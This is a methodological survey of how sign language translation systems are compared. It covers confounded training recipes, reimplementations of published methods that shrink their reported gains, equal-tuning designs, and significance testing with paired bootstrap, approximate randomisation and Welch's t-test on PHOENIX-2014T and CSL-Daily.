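Metric training is still legitimate, since it needs no new labels or videos and any other team could add it. But a paper that compares a metric-trained system with one trained on next-word prediction should also report the former's score before the reward stage, as the RVLF paper does. Adding the same reward stage to C²RL would allow a better comparison.

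### When only the training data change

Systems with the same inputs and the same kind of supervision can still differ in which training examples they kept. Marie and colleagues measured how much this can matter in text translation. They trained systems on data from the WMT 2020 competition with the same software, settings and seed, changing only the maximum sentence length in the training set, measured in subword tokens.

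| Longest training sentence | English to German | Japanese to English |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 30.9 | 20.4 |
| 100 | 30.8 | 20.5 |
| 80 | 29.8 | 20.0 |
| 60 | 26.6 | 18.5 |

Reducing the length limit for training sentences from 120 to 60 lowered the German score by 4.3 BLEU points. The experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from having less training data and how much from having fewer long sentences, but the cause hardly matters to a reviewer. Length filtering is so routine that papers rarely mention it, and here it changed the score by more than most new methods do.

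Marie and colleagues also use their results to show how a comparison can mislead. Their best German system scored 31.5 with a length limit of 120 and no truecasing, a step that standardises capital letters. Another system scored 30.8 with a limit of 100 and truecasing. Someone who compared only these two might attribute the whole 0.7-point difference to truecasing, although the length limit also changed. Marie and colleagues report that 38.5% of papers from 2019 and 2020 claimed a better method when the systems compared used different data. Their rule that compared systems should use identical data exempts methods that depend on a particular dataset or way of preparing it.

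PHOENIX-2014T is less exposed to this problem because nearly everyone trains on the same 7,096 short items. But video length can also be limited. RVLF caps videos at 300 frames to fit into memory, which affects only 23 training videos in PHOENIX-2014T, but 14% of those in How2Sign and 30% in OpenASL, a collection of American Sign Language videos from the web. Rao and colleagues suspect that a competing team with larger graphics cards cut less, and that this explains part of the difference between the two teams' results on those datasets. Reviewers can ask for the frame limit.

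### A record of four systems

The record below covers four systems on PHOENIX-2014T. All four start from the same test videos and automatically compute their listed inputs from them.

| | GFSLT-VLP | SEM-SLT | RVLF | TwoStream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Video frames | Precomputed frame features | Keypoints, and image features of hands and face | Video frames and keypoints |
| Supervision from PHOENIX | Sentences | Sentences and their embeddings | Sentences, then BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L as reward | Sentences and human glosses |
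| Outside models and data | Image model, parts of mBART | Image model, embedding model, Wikipedia, mBART | Keypoint estimator, DINOv2, parts of mBART, Qwen3-8B | Keypoint estimator, video model trained on human actions, mBART |
| Published BLEU-4 | 21.44 | 24.2 | 27.86 | 28.95 |

The data table in the SEM-SLT paper lists 540 development and 629 test sentences, which are the sizes for PHOENIX-2014, an older recognition dataset. This may be a mistake in the table, since a copy of the system scored 23.7 on all 642 items of the correct test set.

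A claim about whole systems can still hold despite these differences. The keypoint estimator and the language model are parts of the system and run without human help, and it would be strange to penalize a system for using good parts. But the comparison has to state its rules, including whether glosses are allowed. If they are, all four systems qualify and TwoStream has the highest score; otherwise, TwoStream is excluded and RVLF leads.

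A researcher deciding what to build next needs a method claim, but can't attribute a score gap between two columns of the record to one row if other rows also differ. Every pair here differs in at least three rows, including the score. The table lists what each pair supports if the scoring matches and the gap is larger than chance would explain.

| Pair | Gap | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
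| SEM-SLT over GFSLT-VLP | 2.8 | SEM-SLT scores higher without glosses | Embeddings are better supervision than matching videos with sentences |
| RVLF over GFSLT-VLP | 6.4 | RVLF scores higher without glosses | Metric training is worth 6.4 points |
| TwoStream over GFSLT-VLP | 7.5 | A system with glosses scores higher than one without | Glosses are worth 7.5 points |
| RVLF over SEM-SLT | 3.7 | RVLF scores higher without glosses | Keypoints are better than frame features |
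| TwoStream over SEM-SLT | 4.8 | A system with glosses scores higher than one without | Glosses are better supervision than embeddings |
| TwoStream over RVLF | 1.1 | TwoStream scores higher if glosses are allowed | Glosses are now worth only 1.1 points |

For several of the unsupported claims, one of the papers contains a better number. Metric training added 1.03 points to RVLF, not 6.4. In the shared code from *Sign Language Transformers*, embeddings did about as well as glosses, which readers could not have inferred from the 4.8-point gap. TwoStream, which leads RVLF, learned only from labels, while RVLF also trained on the metric. Before its reward stage, RVLF was 2.1 points behind, and nobody has reported a TwoStream score with a reward stage.

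## Separating the new method from architecture and training settings

Two systems with the same input and labels can still differ in far more than the new idea one of them introduces. GFSLT-VLP, SignCL, FLa-LLM and C²RL all build on the same image network and on mBART, yet their published scores range from 21.44 to 26.75. Experiments by Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues in a shared codebase help show how much of that range the new ideas explain. The best idea they tested added about one point.

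### The original recipes

The table lists the settings of the five systems in the running example. Batch size is the number of training items a system processes before each weight update, and an epoch is one pass through the training set. SGD and Adam are optimisers, and Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Arrows lead from pretraining to translation training.

| | GFSLT-VLP | Sign2GPT | SignCL | FLa-LLM | C²RL |
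|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image network | ResNet18 | DINOv2 | ResNet18 | ResNet18 | ResNet18 |
| Language model | mBART, 3 layers | XGLM | mBART, 3 layers | mBART, 12 layers | mBART, 12 layers |
| Batch size | 16 → 8 | 8 → 8 | 128 → 128 (uncertain) | 16 → 16 | 64 → 128 |
| Optimiser | SGD | Adam | SGD | SGD → Adam | SGD → Adam |
| Epochs | 80 → 200 | 100 → 100 | 80 → 200 | 75 → unknown | 200 → 80 |
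| Frames | All, up to 300 | A subsample | All, up to 300 | One in four | One in four |

Even these settings were hard to establish. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues give SignCL's batch size as 128, but Ye and colleagues write that all their training details match GFSLT-VLP's, which would make it 16 in pretraining and 8 in translation training. The compiled list also disagrees with the original papers on other models. It gives a pretraining batch size of 8 for GFSLT-VLP and half the frames for FLa-LLM and C²RL. For FLa-LLM, it gives 100 epochs of pretraining and 75 of translation training, but Chen and colleagues chose 75 epochs for pretraining because 100 gave worse results.

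Some of these settings barely affect the score. FLa-LLM scored 22.96 BLEU-4 with all frames, 23.04 with half and 23.09 with a quarter. Using a quarter cut the first stage of training from 17.9 hours to 4.75.

Training length matters much more. Zhou and colleagues report that GFSLT-VLP scored 18.23 on the development set after 40 epochs of translation training, 20.42 after 80 and 22.12 after 200. They note that gloss-based systems usually train for no more than 100 epochs. A team that followed this practice and stopped GFSLT-VLP at 80 epochs would have a baseline 1.7 points too low, and could then report a gain from a new method that has no effect.

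The best evidence of how much training settings matter is a comparison that neither of the original papers makes, between FLa-LLM and one version of the system in *C²RL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). That version's encoder learned only by translating, with a small three-layer translation model attached, before mBART replaced the small model. This is almost exactly FLa-LLM's idea, but the C²RL version scored 25.72 and FLa-LLM scored 23.09. The C²RL version trained its encoder for longer, used larger batches in both stages and added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to limit memorisation. The two teams overlap and their methods are nearly the same, yet the 2.63-point gap is larger than FLa-LLM's published lead over GFSLT-VLP.

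### One codebase, three seeds

Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues started from GFSLT-VLP's public settings. They trained on a single GPU with a batch size of 8, half the original size, so they also halved the pretraining learning rate to 0.005. Every rebuilt system used ResNet18, then layers that combine neighbouring frames, then a transformer encoder, and kept up to 300 frames per video. They trained each system three times, with seeds 0, 42 and 100, and reported the average.

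They then changed the baseline in four ways:

- **SignCL:** They added its training term to both stages, using the loss from the official code.
- **CiCo matching, the first component of C²RL:** GFSLT-VLP squeezes a whole video into one vector and a whole sentence into another, and learns to bring the right pairs together. CiCo compares parts of the video with individual words and combines the results.
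- **FLa-LLM:** They pretrained the encoder by translation, froze it and attached a 12-layer mBART.
- **Full C²RL:** They pretrained on CiCo matching and translation together, then froze part of the encoder and attached a 12-layer mBART.

Only the SignCL experiment makes a single clear change to the baseline, although the paper describes the conditions as identical. The FLa-LLM and full C²RL experiments also change the size of the language model, freeze weights that the baseline keeps training, and run for different numbers of epochs. The CiCo experiment keeps the small language model, but the paper doesn't make clear whether that experiment used GFSLT-VLP's training lengths or C²RL's.

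The settings also had to change between datasets. On CSL-Daily, the baseline's validation loss (its error on held-out data) began to rise early in training. The team took this as a sign that the learning rate was too high. They cut it to 0.001 and shortened the translation stage to at most 80 epochs.

### Reported and rebuilt gains

The table shows BLEU-4 gains over GFSLT-VLP. The reported gains are measured against its published scores of 21.44 on PHOENIX-2014T and 11.00 on CSL-Daily. The rebuilt gains are measured against the rebuilt baseline, which averaged 21.97 and 10.41 on the same datasets. Brackets show the rebuilt score and its spread across seeds.

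| Method | PHOENIX, reported | PHOENIX, rebuilt | CSL-Daily, reported | CSL-Daily, rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SignCL | +1.30 | +0.38 (22.35 ± 0.28) | +5.16 | +0.81 (11.22 ± 0.18) |
| FLa-LLM | +1.65 | −2.13 (19.84 ± 0.28) | +3.20 | −0.15 (10.26 ± 0.40) |
| C²RL, CiCo matching only | +3.39 | +0.98 (22.95 ± 0.63) | – | +1.62 (12.03 ± 0.06) |
| Full C²RL | +5.31 | −0.56 (21.41 ± 0.43) | +10.61 | +1.10 (11.51 ± 0.27) |

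Every gain shrank, and on PHOENIX two turned into losses. CiCo matching did best on both datasets. The largest published gain, C²RL's 10.61 points on CSL-Daily, came down to about a tenth of its size. (Whether a gain as small as 0.38 is more than luck with the seeds is a separate question.)

The ranking of the methods also changed. In the C²RL paper, adding the translation task to CiCo matching raised the score by 1.92 points. In the rebuild, the version with both tasks scored lower than matching alone, by 1.54 points on PHOENIX and 0.52 on CSL-Daily. The translation task may not be the cause, because the rebuild used a 3-layer mBART for one version and a 12-layer mBART for the other, while the original paper used the same mBART for both.

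### Why the gains shrank

#### FLa-LLM

The rebuilt FLa-LLM scored 3.25 points below the published result. Both papers report scores after each training stage, which helps locate the source of the gap.

| | After the first stage | After the second stage | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.69 | 23.09 | +5.40 |
| Rebuilt | 19.50 | 19.84 | +0.34 |

The first stage went better in the rebuild than in the original. The problem appeared when Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues added the larger language model, which is the step the original paper is about. The score rose quickly and then stalled, and they suspect overfitting, meaning that the system had begun to memorise its training data.

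They had used SGD for this stage, but the original used Adam, so they tried that too. The system scored 20.24 with a learning rate of 0.000005 and 21.09 with a tenth of that. Changing the optimiser and its learning rate thus raised the score by up to 1.25 points, in what appear to be single runs, and reduced the gap to the baseline from 2.13 points to 0.88. They also tried separate learning rates for mBART and the layer that feeds it, as in the original, but at half the original values. Training became unstable, and they stopped it. Since the original system trained stably at twice those rates, something else about the two setups must differ.

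The paper suggests that the missing 3.25 points may come from the narrower encoder, the frame sampling and the larger batch, and says that Chen and colleagues' tests support such choices, but those tests offer little support. Frame sampling made a difference of 0.13 points, and making the small translation model wider and one layer deeper lowered the score by 0.60. Together that is less than a quarter of the gap, and Chen and colleagues report no test of batch size. Either implementation could also contain a mistake, but FLa-LLM has no public code to check.

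#### SignCL

For SignCL, Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues suspect that using a batch size of 8 instead of 128 weakened the contrastive loss. This would be a good explanation for the part of training that matches videos with sentences, where the other sentences in the batch serve as wrong answers. A batch of 8 gives each video 7 wrong answers, while a batch of 128 gives it 127.

Batch size is a less convincing explanation for SignCL's own term. That term compares frames within one video, so a larger batch doesn't give any frame more frames to compare with.

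The SignCL result is puzzling because its original paper included a controlled comparison. On CSL-Daily, Ye and colleagues retrained GFSLT-VLP and got 11.10, then added their term and got 16.16. Applying the term only in pretraining gave 15.85, and only in translation training 15.98. The full gain of 5.06 points is about six times the 0.81 points that the same addition gave in the rebuild. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues mention that other researchers have also failed to reach the published SignCL scores.

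#### C²RL

C²RL's reported gains combine the effects of several changes. The version with CiCo matching alone used a 12-layer mBART, larger batches and more dropout than GFSLT-VLP, so its 3.39-point lead, at a score of 24.83, includes the effects of those differences. When Chen and colleagues replaced mBART with a lightweight three-layer translator, the full system's features scored somewhat above 22. By that measure, mBART accounts for up to four points of C²RL's 26.75.

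The rebuild omitted the extra dropout and the large batches to keep its own experiments consistent. Its language model may also have received features from fewer layers. The C²RL paper counts the transformer blocks as part of the visual encoder whose features go to mBART, while the rebuild passed on only the output of the layers before those blocks. A similar choice changed the score by half a point in FLa-LLM's tests, so this probably isn't the main cause of the score difference.

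### When a method depends on its recipe

The number of points a method adds can depend on the training recipe, so the gain measured in the rebuild may not hold in another codebase. The original GFSLT-VLP paper, by Zhou and colleagues, provides an example. It reports training the system with and without the paper's pretraining, and with light or strong augmentation, meaning random changes to the position, colour and timing of the training videos.

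| Augmentation | Without pretraining | With pretraining | Gain from pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 19.66 | 19.77 | +0.11 |
| Strong | 18.41 | 21.44 | +3.03 |

Pretraining would seem useless if tested only with light augmentation, and strong augmentation would seem harmful if tested only without pretraining. Together they gave the best result in the table. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Here the gain from pretraining is 2.92 points larger with strong augmentation than with light augmentation.

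The table also shows that the 1.78-point gain given earlier for GFSLT-VLP over the same network without pretraining, from 19.66 to 21.44, combines the effects of pretraining and strong augmentation, and that neither would have produced the full gain alone.

The gain from CiCo matching varied even more between systems. *Selective Contrastive Learning For Gloss Free Sign Language Translation* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested it in a system that chooses which mismatched videos and sentences appear together in a batch. Replacing GFSLT-VLP's single-vector matching with CiCo raised that system's score from 14.85 to 25.30, a gain of 10.45 points. The same substitution added 0.98 points in the common codebase.

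Most of CiCo's 10.45-point lead over single-vector matching in Lai and colleagues' table comes from single-vector matching making their system worse, so the full gap does not measure CiCo's benefit. Their system scored 21.97 with no matching at all, and single-vector matching brought it well below that, whereas it helps in GFSLT-VLP's setup. The reason may be that Lai and colleagues' system keeps the text encoder frozen and trains only small add-on matrices in mBART.

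The dataset can matter as much as the training method. When Lai and colleagues added ordinary contrastive matching with random batches, they gained 0.06 points on PHOENIX-2014T and 4.28 on CSL-Daily. They attribute the difference to subject matter, because random batches of PHOENIX-2014T's weather forecasts contain many nearly identical sentences, which make poor negative examples.

#### What Sign2GPT's failure means

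Sign2GPT is the clearest example of why scores from the common setup shouldn't be used to judge the published systems. When Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues rebuilt its pseudo-gloss pretraining in that setup, the score was so far below the original that they left it out of their results table. They then ran Sign2GPT's own code, which uses a DINOv2 image network and an XGLM language model, and came close to the published results.

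Without public code, the failed attempt would have looked like evidence against the paper. The published system works, but its pretraining idea doesn't transfer to a smaller image network and language model, at least not without further tuning.

The same reasoning applies to C²RL, except that nobody outside the original team can run its code. The 21.41 from the rebuilt version doesn't show that the published 26.75 is wrong, because no one repeated the experiment that produced it. A shared setup tests an idea under only one set of conditions, and these conditions came from GFSLT-VLP. The baseline therefore used settings its developers had tuned for it, and the newer ideas were tested with those same settings.

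An author who defends a method by saying that it needs large batches, a 12-layer mBART and extra dropout is now claiming only that the idea adds five points in combination with those settings. That may well be true, but the original paper has to show it by training the old method with the same settings. The C²RL paper comes closest when it feeds GFSLT-VLP's features to the same translation models as its own. C²RL's features did better, which is decent evidence for its pretraining as a whole, though the encoders that produced the two sets of features still came from different recipes.

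### Designs for a fair comparison

A researcher who wants to know what a method contributes has four main designs to choose from.

| Design | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Running the original code | Whether the published system reaches its score | The method and the recipe stay mixed together |
| Rebuilding ideas in one codebase | Whether an idea helps under the shared settings | The settings may suit one method better than the others |
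| Giving every method an equal tuning budget | Which method does best when each has suitable settings | A small budget or a poorly chosen search range favours methods that are easy to tune |
| Adding or removing one component | What the component does inside one system | The version without it may have unsuitable settings |

If the original code is available, running it is the natural first step. This takes one training run per seed and shows whether a reimplementation scored low because the original result was wrong or because the method needs its original architecture and training settings.

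Adding or removing a component is the design that takes the least work, and most papers include some form of it. A reviewer should check the absolute score of the weaker version before looking at the difference. FLa-LLM's two-stage training beats joint training by 23.09 to 12.90, but GFSLT-VLP's network, trained jointly from the start without any pretraining on signing, scored 19.66. FLa-LLM's joint version was therefore probably trained with settings that didn't suit it. The 14.85 for single-vector matching in Lai and colleagues' paper has the same problem. When the version without the new component scores far below older and simpler systems, most of the improvement may come from compensating for poor settings.

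A component's measured value also depends on whether researchers add it to an old system or remove it from a new one. Ye and colleagues added SignCL to GFSLT-VLP, whose settings predate SignCL and so can't have been chosen to favor it. Removing a component from a finished system usually exaggerates the component's value, because the developers tuned everything else with it in place.

#### Equal tuning

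The most direct way to deal with this is to give each method an equal tuning budget, meaning the same number of trials and the same freedom to vary settings such as learning rate, batch size and dropout, and to pick the best settings on the development set. The rebuild tested more than one learning rate for several methods, but it didn't give each method a fixed number of trials. FLa-LLM gained 1.25 points from a handful of attempts with Adam, and nobody knows what a similar effort would have done for the full C²RL or the baseline. The scores from those attempts also seem to be test scores, so picking the best of them would slightly inflate FLa-LLM's result.

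Authors tend to spend much more time tuning their own system than the baseline. Müller and colleagues recommend that researchers who translate glosses into text optimise their baselines with methods that already work for translation with little data. The same advice applies to video. Reviewers have to ask for strong baselines, presumably because they are tedious to build and make the new method look worse.

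Few academic groups have enough compute to run a large search for every method when each trial means training on video. A compromise that takes less compute is to train the old and new methods under both recipes, as in the augmentation table. That makes four configurations, or twelve training runs with three seeds each. For C²RL, this would mean training GFSLT-VLP with C²RL's batch sizes, dropout and 12-layer mBART, and training C²RL's objectives with GFSLT-VLP's settings. If the new method scores higher under both recipes, the claim that it is better is well supported. If it scores higher only under its own recipe, the paper can still claim an improvement if it states that condition.

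### Re-evaluations in other fields

Language modeling researchers found that gains shrink under controlled conditions before sign language researchers did. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2018) re-examined networks that predict the next word of a text. Several new designs had been reported to beat the LSTM, a network type from the 1990s. When the researchers used an automatic search to tune both the LSTM and the newer designs, the LSTM performed better.

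On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of newspaper text, their LSTM reached a perplexity of 58.3. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each next word, so lower is better. The published figures were 65.4 for recurrent highway networks and 62.4 for a design that another team found by automated search. The latter had more than twice as many parameters as the LSTM. For years, the newer designs had been outscoring LSTMs that were not properly tuned.

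Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) reached a similar conclusion in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*. Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, such as photographs of the same bird species. Papers in the field claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of older methods, but part of the progress came from better image networks. On a standard set of bird photographs, replacing one pretrained network with a newer one raised accuracy by about ten points before any metric learning. When the researchers gave all the methods the same network and tuned each with 50 rounds of automatic search, they found that improvements over time had been "marginal at best".

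Both studies tuned the methods equally, so their results are harder to dismiss than those of a reimplementation that trains every method with the same settings. Defenders of a losing method can't easily argue that the settings favoured the baseline, but they can still argue, sometimes correctly, that their method would win with a different image network or a larger dataset.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested published language models on mathematics problems under one standard procedure. Many were small models that other groups had trained further with reinforcement learning. When only the random seed changed, scores on small tests had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points. One popular test, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has just 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Prompt wording, sampling settings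 and hardware also affected scores. Under the standard procedure, most reinforcement learning methods brought only modest improvements, far smaller than their papers had claimed, while training on worked solutions helped more consistently.

The researchers in this study tested models that others had already trained, so the study is more like running Sign2GPT's own code than like the sign language rebuild. This avoids the objection that they used the wrong batch size, but it also means their results can't separate a training method from the data and settings its developers chose. A reinforcement learning method that did poorly might do well with better data or settings.

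## Judging whether a difference is larger than chance variation

Even in a well-controlled comparison, one system can outscore another by chance. In the shared codebase, SignCL's training term raised BLEU-4 on PHOENIX-2014T by 0.38 points. With different test sentences or random seeds, the result might have been a gain of a full point or a small loss.

### What a "±" covers

Luck can affect a score through the choice of test sentences, the training seed, and the choice of which run to report. Papers use "±" for different kinds of variation, so a reviewer has to find out what it measures in each case.

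| What varies | How to measure it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test sentences | Resample the test set and rescore the same output | SEM-SLT in the PHOENIX audit, 23.7 ± 2.1 |
| Training seed | Train the system again with other seeds | Rebuilt GFSLT-VLP, 21.97 ± 0.27 |
| Choice of the best run | Report all the runs, or at least how many there were | Rarely reported |

Czehmann and colleagues call the audit's ranges confidence intervals but don't give a level. It is almost certainly 95%, because Hamidullah, who also worked on the audit, reported 24.2 ± 1.9 for SEM-SLT on the same test set in a paper with other colleagues, which stated that this was a 95% interval over resampled test sentences. In the rebuild by Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues, the "±" is instead the standard deviation of the scores from three seeds.

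The two numbers are also on different scales, because the audit's 2.1 is the half-width of a 95% interval, which is about two standard deviations. It therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 1.05 points, about four times the 0.27 from changing the seed. Neither figure includes the other kind of variation.

### Bootstrap resampling

BLEU is not an average of sentence scores, so the textbook formula for the uncertainty of an average doesn't apply. Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, described a way around this called bootstrap resampling. For PHOENIX-2014T it works like this:

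1. Draw 642 items at random from the 642 test items, putting each one back after drawing it. Some items come up two or three times, and about 37% don't come up at all.
2. Compute BLEU on the drawn items, using the translations that the system has already produced.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and sort the scores.
4. Discard the 25 highest and the 25 lowest. The remaining scores span the 95% confidence interval.

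The method needs no new translations or training. Koehn checked it with a Spanish–English system that scored 28.9 on 30,000 sentences. He drew 100 test sets of 300 sentences each from those 30,000 and computed an interval from each set. Of the 100 intervals, 97 contained 28.9.

These test sets took sentences from all over the collection, and their scores ranged from 27 to 31. Scores on blocks of 300 consecutive sentences ranged from 21 to 37, because neighbouring sentences tend to be similarly hard. PHOENIX items from one forecast share an interpreter and the day's weather, but the bootstrap treats them as independent. The audit's intervals may therefore be too narrow for new forecasts, and they don't apply to interpreters other than the nine in the dataset.

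### The paired test

To compare two systems, a researcher draws a resample of the test items and scores both systems on it. After 1,000 resamples, Koehn counts how often each system won. If one won at least 95% of the time, he calls it better at the 95% level. The researcher can also record the score difference in each resample and take the middle 95% of those differences as an interval.

Four invented resamples show why using the same items helps:

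| Resample | System A | System B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.0 | 22.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 23.5 | 25.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 22.3 | 23.6 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 22.1 | 1.7 |

Each system's score moves by about three points, but the difference moves by only 0.4. A resample with many easy sentences raises both scores, and the subtraction removes most of that shared movement. In the formula for the variance of a difference, the covariance term represents it:

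$$\text{Var}(B - A) = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B)$$

A published interval for each system gives the two variances but not the covariance. Estimating the covariance requires both systems' translations of every test sentence, so a researcher can't run a paired test against a copied score. GFSLT-VLP's score of 21.44 covers the whole test set and doesn't show which sentences the system translated well. A file of its translations would be enough, even without the code or the trained weights.

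The gain in precision can be large. *Statistical Machine Translation Systems of English-Pnar Language Pair* (2026) reports a paired bootstrap on only 371 sentences. Adding a component that handles word order raised BLEU by 3.72 points, with a 95% interval from 3.16 to 4.30, much narrower than the audit's intervals for single systems on 642 sentences. However, the two versions were variants of one system and probably made many of the same mistakes. Scores for systems from different teams would usually covary less, which would widen the interval.

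A common alternative is approximate randomisation, which Riezler and Maxwell (2005) proposed for machine translation. It swaps the two systems' translations of each test sentence with a probability of one half, then recomputes the difference in BLEU. If the systems are equivalent, the swaps should not change this difference on average. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. SacreBLEU offers both tests. Its documentation includes a pair of systems 0.1 points apart, with p-values of 0.31 from the bootstrap and 0.81 from randomisation, both well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

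### Two comparisons from the audit

SpaMo scored 22.2 ± 2.0 in the audit, and SEM-SLT scored 23.7 ± 2.1. If their errors were unrelated, the covariance would be zero and the half-width of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{2.0^2 + 2.1^2} = 2.9$$

The difference of 1.5 points would then have an interval from −1.4 to 4.4. This includes zero, so the published intervals don't establish which system scores higher. A positive correlation between the two scores across resamples would narrow the interval:

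| Correlation | Half-width | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 | −1.4 to 4.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.6 to 3.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.2 to 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 to 2.4 |

SEM-SLT's lead would be significant if the correlation were above about 0.73, which is plausible for two systems that translate the same videos. Czehmann and colleagues conclude from the width of the intervals that BLEU can't separate the middle systems. They had both systems' output and could have run the paired test, which might have separated the two.

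TwoStream-SLT scored 28.2 ± 2.1, which is 4.5 points above SEM-SLT. Even if the two scores are treated as uncorrelated, the interval for the difference is 4.5 ± 3.0, or 1.5 to 7.5. A paired test would almost certainly narrow that interval, so the lead isn't due to the choice of test sentences.

Two systems' scores can differ by more than chance variation even when their intervals overlap. Some readers check for overlap instead of calculating the interval for the difference, which is too strict a test. For example, the intervals 24 ± 2.1 and 27.5 ± 2.1 overlap, but the difference is 3.5 ± 3.0, an interval that excludes zero.

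Putting an interval around only one of the scores is also a mistake. Hamidullah and colleagues write that their method, SEM-SLT, "significantly outperforms" other gloss-free approaches. The lower end of its interval, 22.3, is above GFSLT-VLP's published 21.44, but GFSLT-VLP was tested on the same small sample of sentences, so its score is uncertain too. If GFSLT-VLP's half-width is 2.0, like SpaMo's, the 2.8-point difference between the systems has an unpaired half-width of 2.8. The result is borderline, and settling it would require GFSLT-VLP's output.

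### How large a gap the test can find

Koehn also measured how often the paired test detects a real difference. He compared pairs of systems whose scores on 30,000 sentences were known and counted how often smaller test sets led to the right conclusion at the 95% level.

| Gap on 30,000 sentences | 300 sentences | 600 sentences | 3,000 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 10% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 60% | 84% | 100% |
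| 2.0 | 65% | 96% | 100% |
| 4.3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

PHOENIX-2014T's 642 test sentences put it nearest the middle column by sentence count, but in total words it is closer to Koehn's 300-sentence sets, because its references average 12.2 words and his sentences averaged about 30. A paired test on PHOENIX could therefore easily miss a real gap of 1.5 points and would usually miss one of half a point. Koehn warns that these rates depend on how similar the systems are.

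*An Automatic Evaluation of the WMT22 General Machine Translation Task* (2022) reports that every BLEU difference above 0.9 points in that competition was significant. A reviewer shouldn't use 0.9 as a threshold for PHOENIX, because the test sentences and the systems are different.

#### A 6.8-point difference from one sentence

Marie and colleagues showed that even a large difference in BLEU can be statistically insignificant. They took a Japanese–English system's output from the 2020 WMT competition and replaced only the last sentence with one token repeated 10,000 times. BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7, but the difference was not significant under the paired bootstrap test. The same change to a Chinese–English system's output lowered BLEU from 36.6 to 32.2, and that difference was not significant either.

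This happens because about 37% of resamples leave out the altered sentence, and in those the two outputs are identical and tie. The original output can score higher in only about 63% of resamples, however much the altered sentence lowers the total score. BLEU drops so far because it pools the counts from all sentences, and the 10,000 extra tokens are nearly all wrong.

The test correctly does not count this defect as evidence about the other sentences. The defect may still matter to users, since Marie and colleagues chose it to imitate what a faulty program might do with a very long input. A reviewer can spot it from the output length that SacreBLEU prints beside the score.

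A significant difference in BLEU can also be misleading, because it doesn't establish a difference in translation quality. In that Japanese–English competition, the top system's 1.1-point BLEU lead over the runner-up was significant under the paired bootstrap. On chrF, a metric based on runs of characters, the runner-up was slightly ahead, but the difference wasn't significant. Human judges ranked the runner-up first.

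Marie and colleagues found that the share of machine translation papers testing for significance peaked at 65% in 2011 and fell sharply after 2016. Copying scores from other papers became common over roughly the same period. It was rare before 2015, but nearly 40% of papers did it in 2019 and 2020. A team that has only a copied score for its baseline can't run the paired test, which needs both systems' outputs.

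### Variation between training runs

A paired bootstrap compares two particular trained copies. If each team trained its system once, the test can't show whether another training run would have given the same result. Clark, Dyer and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Better Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Machine Translation* (2011). For each of two Chinese–English translation systems of an older kind, they repeated the final tuning step, which has random elements, 300 times.

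The new system averaged 49.9 BLEU and the baseline 48.4. The baseline's score had a standard deviation of 1.6 points due to the choice of test sentences and 0.5 points due to the tuning run. The researchers then picked single runs and compared them using approximate randomisation, as someone with only one run per system would. They repeated this for two German–English systems with 50 runs each and an average gap of only 0.2 points.

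| Runs compared | p-value, Chinese–English | p-value, German–English |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky baseline, unlucky new system | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Median run of each | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Unlucky baseline, lucky new system | 0.0003 | 0.003 |

The p-values within each column differ only because of which runs Clark and colleagues picked. A team that happened to get the last row could report a highly significant improvement, while another team with the same two systems could report none. When they included five runs of each system in the test, 95% of the p-values for the Chinese–English pair were between 0.001 and 0.034. Clark and colleagues recommend at least three runs, and more when the expected effect is small.

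The English–Pnar paper reports that the same kind of tuning lowered BLEU by 2.50 points, and calls the effect robust because the paired bootstrap gave a p-value below 0.001. That p-value accounts only for variation in the test sentences, so another tuning run might still have done less harm.

#### Three seeds per system

The rebuilt systems' three seeds let a reader test whether the differences between systems are larger than the variation between runs. Welch's t-test divides the difference between two averages by its standard error. It doesn't assume that both systems vary equally:

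$$t = \frac{m_2 - m_1}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

Here m is a system's average score, s its standard deviation and n its number of runs. For SignCL against the baseline on PHOENIX-2014T,

$$t = \frac{22.35 - 21.97}{\sqrt{0.27^2/3 + 0.28^2/3}} = \frac{0.38}{0.225} \approx 1.7$$

With so few runs, t has to exceed about 2.8 for a difference to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 1.96 for large samples. The exact threshold depends on the number of runs and on how unequal the two standard deviations are. The table also includes CiCo matching, which scored 22.95 ± 0.63, and the same two comparisons on CSL-Daily.

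| Comparison with the baseline | Gain | t | t needed at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SignCL, PHOENIX-2014T | 0.38 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| CiCo matching, PHOENIX-2014T | 0.98 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| SignCL, CSL-Daily | 0.81 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| CiCo matching, CSL-Daily | 1.62 | 15.6 | 3.6 |

Both gains on CSL-Daily pass the test, but neither gain on PHOENIX-2014T does. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues don't specify which of the two usual formulas for the standard deviation they used. If they used the one not assumed here, every t would be about a fifth lower, but none of these results would change. The test also assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve, and three runs are too few to check this.

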